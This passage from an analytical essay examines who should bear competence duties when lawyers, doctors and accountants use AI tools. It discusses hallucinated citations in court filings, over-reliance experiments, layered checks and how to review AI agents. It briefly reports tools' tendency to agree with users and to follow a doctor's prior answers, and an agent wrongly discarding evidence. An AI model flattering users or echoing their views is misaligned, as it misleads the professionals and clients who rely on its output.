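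The decisions also lag behind the mistakes. In *Mata*, almost four months passed between the filing and the sanctions. Many decisions from the third quarter must concern documents filed in the spring or earlier, so AI models released this autumn can't explain a drop in those decisions.

Charlotin's effort may also have varied. In December 2025 he was adding five or six cases a day and told Bloomberg Law that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". He relies partly on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, each of which can miss cases. In early June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, he listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797. The decrease may well be real, but the figures so far don't establish it.

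### Who makes the errors

Pfefferkorn's sample covers American court orders issued between June 2023 and October 7, 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved some version of ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools.

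The figures describe only the lawyers whom courts caught, and don't show that small firms make more errors per filing. Small firms dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would make up much of any sample. Large firms may also have someone who checks citations before a brief goes out. Comparing error rates would require the number of AI-assisted filings from each kind of firm, which nobody has.

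Lawyers are also a minority in the database. Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 cases, while her download contained 160 American cases involving people without a lawyer, to whom no competence rule applies.

### Literacy or better models

Charlotin credits the decrease to awareness of hallucinations and improved models, according to Henderson, while Robert reports that he gives most of the credit to the technology. The database can't show how much each contributed. The number of recorded cases depends on

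N × e × (1 − d) × s

As in the checking formula, e is the error rate and d is the share of errors caught, but here both are counted by filing. N is the number of AI-assisted filings, and s is the share of uncaught faulty filings that end up in the database.

Suppose there are 100,000 filings, 5% start with an error, checking fixes 60% of those, and a fifth of the uncorrected errors reach the database. The database would record 400 cases. That number would fall to 320 if either better models cut the initial error rate to 4% or better-informed lawyers fixed 68% of the errors.

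The other two quantities are changing too. AI use is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. In the example, a 25% rise in filings would cancel either improvement and return the count to 400. Courts may be noticing a smaller share of errors, because fake cases are easier to spot than subtler mistakes. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. But a duty to report opponents would raise the count even if lawyers made no more errors.

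Model improvement isn't a complete explanation either. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which describes Liu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT models, adds that newer models put more citations in each document and draw them from less familiar cases. Many briefs can therefore still contain a fake citation even if the error rate per citation falls.

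Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough clue to whether bar opinions and compulsory courses help, because these reach only lawyers, while better models reach everyone. If the courses were making a large difference, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of the cases. In Pfefferkorn's download from October 2025, lawyers made up about 42% of the American cases in the two groups. Subtracting her figures from Vaquill AI's a year later gives a share of about 39% for the cases added in between, which is hardly any change. But lawyers may have taken up AI faster than everyone else, which would hide an improvement, and news stories about fake cases may have made people without lawyers more careful too.

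A firm could tell the two explanations apart for its own staff by giving them the same kind of seeded-error test every year. The firm plants the errors, so a better model can't change how many there are to find.

### Medicine and accounting

Medicine and accounting appear to have no public record comparable to Charlotin's. In court, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, cases are usually public, and the judge may write a decision about what went wrong. A doctor's visit note goes into a confidential file, where the next reader is usually a colleague with no reason to doubt it. In the penicillin example, the missing allergy might be discovered only if the patient reacted to the amoxicillin, and investigators might then blame the prescribing doctor without asking how the note was written.

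The anonymous reporting that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend could eventually produce a record of AI errors in hospitals, though a voluntary scheme would miss errors that nobody noticed or chose to report. Audit files are confidential, but regulators inspect some of them and could record whether AI contributed to each deficiency they find. The invented references in a Deloitte Australia report were discovered because the client had published it. The lack of a public list of errors by doctors and accountants doesn't show that they make fewer of them than lawyers do.

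## Whether the duty should rest on the user, the firm or the toolmaker

When a brief cites a fake case, the judge may sanction the lawyer who signed it and sometimes the firm, but the company whose tool generated the case usually pays nothing. A competence rule could require users to know how their tools fail, or only to check the output. It could instead put most of the work on the firm that bought the tool or the company that made it.

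Professional bodies can't choose freely among these options. A medical board can suspend a doctor, but only a legislature or a product regulator can order a software company to redesign a screen. Professional bodies can put only indirect pressure on toolmakers, for instance by barring members from using tools whose makers won't disclose known failures.

### The user

The person using the tool often knows something about the case that nobody else does. In the penicillin example, the doctor heard the patient describe her allergy, while the scribe's maker knew nothing about her. The user also answers to the client and can act quickly. A lawyer can open a cited case the same day, but getting a vendor to fix a research tool might take a year.

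The main objection is that people are bad at overseeing machines. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. The paper also found that the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt, because officials can point to the person in charge of the final decision. Suppose a benefits agency buys a poor tool for flagging fraud and answers every complaint by saying that a caseworker reviews each flag. If the caseworker approves nearly all of them, the policy mainly gives the agency someone to blame.

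Green wrote before today's language models, and about government algorithms. Some of these make predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, so the objection is weak for citations. It is much stronger for a risk score that a doctor cannot recalculate.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using it and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. A law firm could meet the evidence requirement fairly cheaply by testing whether its reviewers catch deliberately planted errors before it relies on those reviewers.

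Another objection is that a person with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the clogged pipe that led to the accident had been causing trouble for weeks and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

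LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* without reading the cases, although he had the time and authority to read them. He was therefore not a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. The term would much better describe a doctor whose hospital chooses an AI scribe, doesn't share the audit results and allows two minutes to review each note.

The person operating a machine doesn't always get the blame when it fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A disciplinary body could likewise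 find out what information, time and authority the user had before deciding who was at fault.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that regulators often add a human for the wrong reason. It calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator worried that an algorithm is inflexible adds a person to supply flexibility, without asking whether that person will have enough time or information to do so. The person can then slow the machine down and still have no time for judgment, because the machine works too fast.

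They recommend regulating the whole system of human and machine, and specifying the human's role, such as catching errors or taking responsibility. A rule that makes a lawyer sign a brief can assign responsibility well even if the lawyer rarely catches anything, because the client knows whom to complain to. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions even that, arguing that American policymakers are too quick to assume that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output.

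### A bare duty to check

A rule that only requires checking avoids arguments about what the user understood, because a judge can look up a citation in a minute. A rule such as "Confirm that every cited case exists" will also still make sense when lawyers use some other kind of AI, and it works even if the experts are wrong about why tools invent cases.

It works much less well for errors that don't appear in the text. Morris points out that AI output can be accurate and still create professional risk, for instance if it omits a record that would decide the case or if the lawyer adopts its assumptions without noticing.

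Suppose a tool recommends that an injured roofer accept an $80,000 settlement. Every case and medical bill it cites is real, but the recommendation assumes that he will return to full-time work, which his surgeon doubts. A lawyer who verifies every citation has met a bare duty to check, but the client may still lose years of wages.

Rule-writers could add more specific checks, such as searching the source for facts that would change the advice. But they can only write that rule if they know that tools leave things out, and they have to update it as the tools change. A bare duty to check therefore moves the need to understand the tool from the user to whoever writes the rule. This is sensible for invented citations, which nearly every lawyer may encounter, but it won't work for a lease summariser that skips schedules and has 40 customers, because no professional body will write a rule about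 it.

### What firms and toolmakers can change

A firm can see errors across thousands of outputs, and a toolmaker can fix a problem for every customer at once. Toolmakers also control several of the causes of over-reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues list, including a confident tone, a tendency to agree with the user and the design of the interface. A professional can learn to resist these but can't remove them.

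*Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts limiting liability help to distance AI makers from the harm their products cause, and proposes shifting liability away from the people in the loop and towards those outside it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal took a step in that direction by holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. But the airline had deployed the chatbot to deal with customers, and a lawyer who uses one for research is closer to the airline's position than to the customer's.

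Putting the duty on firms and toolmakers makes the most sense if the changes they can make help people rely on AI appropriately. Experiments so far have had mixed results.

#### Disclaimers and highlighting

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice was good about half the time. One group saw it unaltered, and each of the other three saw one change:

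- a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"
- red or pink highlighting on words that the model had been less sure of
- an argument or calculation that left people to work out the recommended answer themselves.

Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% right after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the advice had it.

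The disclaimer, the highlighting and the unstated answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but only the disclaimer clearly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. On those questions, people shown highlighting or an unstated answer rejected more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more correct advice, though that could be chance. None of the three changes improved appropriate reliance on the jar questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice.

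Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of good advice people accepted by the share of bad advice they accepted. This ratio tends to rise when people become more suspicious. In the earlier example, the score of the user whose course only made them suspicious would rise from 1.5 to 1.67, even though they became slightly worse at telling correct advice from wrong. Highlighting and unstated answers did not clearly improve scores even on this generous measure.

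Another problem with highlighting is that it marks uncertainty about words, not facts. A tool may mark "began" in pink because the model gave "started" a similar probability, yet leave an invented case name unmarked because the model gave that name a high probability.

The disclaimer's success may not last either. Bo and colleagues tested it on only two logic questions, and warn that people learn to ignore a message that never changes. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They found that descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors and rely on the system appropriately in three domains. Toolmakers and firms need error data to write such descriptions, which is a good reason to require them to share that data.

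#### Explanations and evidence

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which showing people more about an AI's advice made them accept more of it, whether it was right or wrong. The advice was about used-car prices, and combined one assessment of a car's photographs with another of its specifications. People who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made no difference to people's decisions.

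In a real product, agreement between two assessments might be evidence that they are right. The experiment shows only that people assume it is, so a toolmaker that reassures users with the message "both checks agree" should know how often both checks are wrong.

Displaying the evidence looks more useful. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. The two documents behind each verdict were a click away in the same window. People mostly named these documents as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right, though they used them less when the system also explained its verdict. In an earlier study with links to outside sources, people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, so they aren't cleanly comparable,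 but they give toolmakers some reason to put the lease clause beside the summary instead of behind a link.

Even so, a tool that never noticed the tenant's right to end the lease will have no clause to display.

Toolmakers may also have a commercial reason to choose displays that encourage over-reliance. In experiments that Blanchard and colleagues describe, the explanations that increased reliance on wrong answers also made answers seem better, and people enjoyed searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A company that chooses designs by asking customers which they prefer could easily make over-reliance worse.

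#### The order of work

A firm can also decide whether the professional or the AI works first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

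The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that matters most to a patient. But the AI scored 87% working alone, so its influence usually helped. A hospital with a weaker tool might get the opposite result. Even with this tool, the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis then changed their diagnosis and next steps for the worse in 8% of cases.

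#### The limits of a duty on firms and toolmakers

Better design can therefore help, but no change tested in these experiments makes a user's own check unnecessary. The toolmaker also doesn't know about the roofer's surgeon, and the maker of a general chatbot may not even know that a lawyer is using it.

Firms are better placed to carry the duty, because they know the work and can choose the tool, the order of work and how much time people have. But in a solo practice, the firm and the user are the same person. Sole practitioners have no central team and little bargaining power with vendors, so they depend most on what toolmakers disclose.

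### When another layer helps

A rule-writer can put duties on the user, the firm and the toolmaker together, so that an error has to get past several checks. If two independent checks each catch 60% of errors, 16% of errors (40% of 40%) get past both.

Checks are rarely independent. Suppose neither check can catch a certain kind of error, such as a missing clause, and these make up a share b of all errors. If each check still catches 60% of errors overall, and the two are otherwise independent, the share that gets past both is

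b + (0.4 − b)² / (1 − b)

| Share of errors neither check can catch | Share that gets past both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 40% | 40% |

In the last row both checks catch exactly the same errors, so the second one adds nothing.

Adding a weak check of a different kind can catch more errors than repeating a strong one. Suppose a set of AI drafts contains 60 invented sources and 40 omissions. A reviewer who looks up every source catches the 60, and a second reviewer who repeats that check catches nothing new. If the second reviewer instead starts from the original documents and finds half of the omissions, that check catches only 20% of all the errors but cuts the number missed from 40 to 20. To choose this check, the reviewer has to know that looking up sources misses omissions, which is the best argument for requiring users to know how tools fail.

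Shared blind spots are common. Elish notes that Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, and the systems still failed together. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations using the same AI system can share its weaknesses, so a second opinion from another firm may not be independent if both firms use the same model.

Everett and colleagues found a less obvious way that one check can influence another. The AI was instructed to analyze each case independently, but when doctors went first, it could see their answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. A firm that wants an independent second opinion should leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

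Adding a layer of review can also weaken the others. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 37%, together they catch about as many errors as one careful reviewer working alone. None of these studies measured whether professionals do this, but a firm could find out by planting errors before and after it adds a reviewer.

A duty on the user adds most when the user has information that the firm and the toolmaker lack, and has the time and authority to act on it. A doctor who remembers a patient's allergy is a useful check on an AI scribe's note, even if the hospital has tested the scribe well. But a doctor who gets only the finished note for a patient someone else examined adds very little, however well they understand AI scribes.

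### Agents

All of these duties are hard to apply to an AI agent, because much of what could go wrong happens before there is an output to review. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to prepare an injury claim, and it takes 200 steps overnight to find records, sort them, build a chronology and draft a letter. Reviewing each step for two minutes would take almost seven hours, possibly longer than doing the work by hand. But if each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that all 200 are right is only 13%. Many of the errors would be harmless, and the agent might correct some itself, but the lawyer wouldn't know which errors those were.

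The Daily Journal column on California's draft raises the question of whether lawyers who must verify an agent's output have to audit every step or only the final product. Auditing every step removes the point of using an agent, but checking only the final product may miss earlier errors. The column quotes the March wording, which the ethics committee had already replaced, but the June text has a similar problem because it calls for professional judgment about "all aspects" of using technology. Morris thinks a literal reading could require lawyers to reconstruct computations that nobody can meaningfully inspect.

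As one solution, the column considers an exception that would leave lawyers with only a duty to check the final output thoroughly. This would fail in an ordinary case. Suppose that at step 14 the agent discards a clinic's records as duplicates, and they include the client's first visit after the accident. Every entry in the finished chronology is accurate, so the lawyer could verify them all and still send a letter that leaves out the best evidence.

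Besides scaling review to risk, Morris would limit the duty to "material" inputs, outputs, recommendations, decisions and actions. Firms would limit what an agent can do and access, test and monitor it, and require a lawyer's approval before it files a document, gives advice or sends an important message. This approach works well for actions such as sending a settlement offer, whose importance is usually obvious in advance. It works less well for the choices an agent makes along the way, whose importance may become clear only later, for example when someone discovers that a discarded "duplicate" wasn't one.

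A list of everything the agent excluded, with the reason for each exclusion, would help. The lawyer could read 30 entries in a few minutes and might recognise the clinic's name. Only the toolmaker can build that list into the product, and the firm can refuse to buy an agent without one. But neither of them knows that the client went to that clinic the day after the accident, so the list is useful only if the lawyer reads it. The lawyer also needs to know that agents can wrongly discard things, or the list will seem like a routine record.

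If an agent asks a lawyer for permission 60 times a day and 59 of the requests are trivial, the lawyer may well approve the important one without reading it. Firms should therefore require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and block some actions completely.

Morris would also let individual lawyers rely on tools and controls their firm has approved, as long as there are no warning signs. Managers would be responsible for investigating vendors, setting up the tools, training and monitoring. This division is fair because a junior lawyer can't test an agent's access controls. But the junior lawyer still needs to recognise a warning sign, such as a chronology with no medical visits in the first month after a serious accident.
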